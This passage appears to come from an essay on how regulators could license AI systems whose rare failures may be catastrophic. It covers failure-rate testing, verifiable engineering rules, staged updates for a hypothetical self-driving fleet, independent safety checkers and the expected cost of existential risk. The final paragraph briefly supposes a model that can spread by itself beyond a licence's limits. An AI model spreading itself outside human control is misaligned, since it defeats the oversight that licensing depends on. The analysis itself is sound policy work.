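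Levy and Perl offer a more exact test, which feeds a system slightly altered versions of real inputs, such as a street scene with added glare, and calculates how often it would make a mistake. They illustrate it with an automatic braking system and a limit of one failure in a billion operating hours. By their formula for sampling error, reducing that error to one in a billion with 99% confidence would take about 2 × 10^18 images, or about 73,000 years at a million images a second. Simply searching for failures would need far fewer images, since 4.6 billion without a mistake would show a failure rate below one in a billion per image. But neither test covers deliberate attacks or conditions outside the chosen range, and a bad update or an unusual event could involve either.

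### Limits that an inspector can check

Some industries avoid unprovable probabilities by setting requirements that engineers can verify. Touzet and colleagues reviewed nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines, and found that all five combine probability estimates with fixed requirements. The US Navy's SUBSAFE program, which aims to keep submarine hulls watertight, doesn't use probability estimates for certification because nobody can verify them. It requires evidence from measurements and tests, such as proof of a hull's strength at a given depth.

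Touzet and colleagues argue from this that the probability of the gravest harms from AI "must be zero", and that governments should fund research into AI systems that engineers can prove safe. They concede that such proofs are not available for current systems. A rule that demands zero probability would therefore forbid any AI system that might cause such harm, whatever its benefits. But aviation's fixed requirements don't demand zero probability. The FAA says that a single failure must not be catastrophic "regardless of its probability", and its guidance still allows for rare combinations of failures. The FAA's rule limits how an aircraft may be built, which inspectors can check.

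A similar rule for the imaginary fleet could require staged releases, in which no update reaches more than 1% of the cars in its first week and the company can withdraw it within an hour. If a fault appears during that week, it kills at most 100 people instead of 10,000. With an exponent of 2, that accident counts as 10,000 deaths, which is less than the 20,000 lives saved, so the regulator can approve the fleet even if such an accident happens every year. Neutral and averse regulators then agree without settling either the exponent or p. An inspector can check the company's logs to confirm that it kept to the limit.

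Dividing the fleet among four suppliers helps much less. Even if the suppliers' faults were independent, the highest acceptable p with an exponent of 2 would rise only from 0.0002 to 0.0008, and a neutral regulator would see no benefit. Butler and Finelli also argue that no experiment can show that separately written programs fail independently at the very low failure rates that matter.

The licence could also require a fallback that does not depend on the AI, because a limit on updates does not protect against a fault that stays hidden for months or an attack on every car at once. Salako and Muhammad describe a design in which a separate checker can reject the main system's plan and hand control to a simple backup that brings the car to a safe state. The FAA warns that using only one such technique is "seldom adequate" and that designers usually need two or more.

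None of these measures is enough for a failure that could kill everyone. Confidence bootstrapping requires people to survive the early failures and learn from them, and a limit on customers does little if the model can spread by itself. According to MIRI's essay, mature industries don't begin operations whose safety they can't guarantee to the required level. Refusing a licence can also lead to deaths. If a system would prevent a million deaths a year, each year of delay means a million more deaths. But if the system's yearly chance of killing everyone were even 0.1%, expected deaths would be 8 million a year. A neutral regulator would then refuse the licence without giving correlated deaths extra weight, and the argument would be about whether 0.1% is the right estimate.
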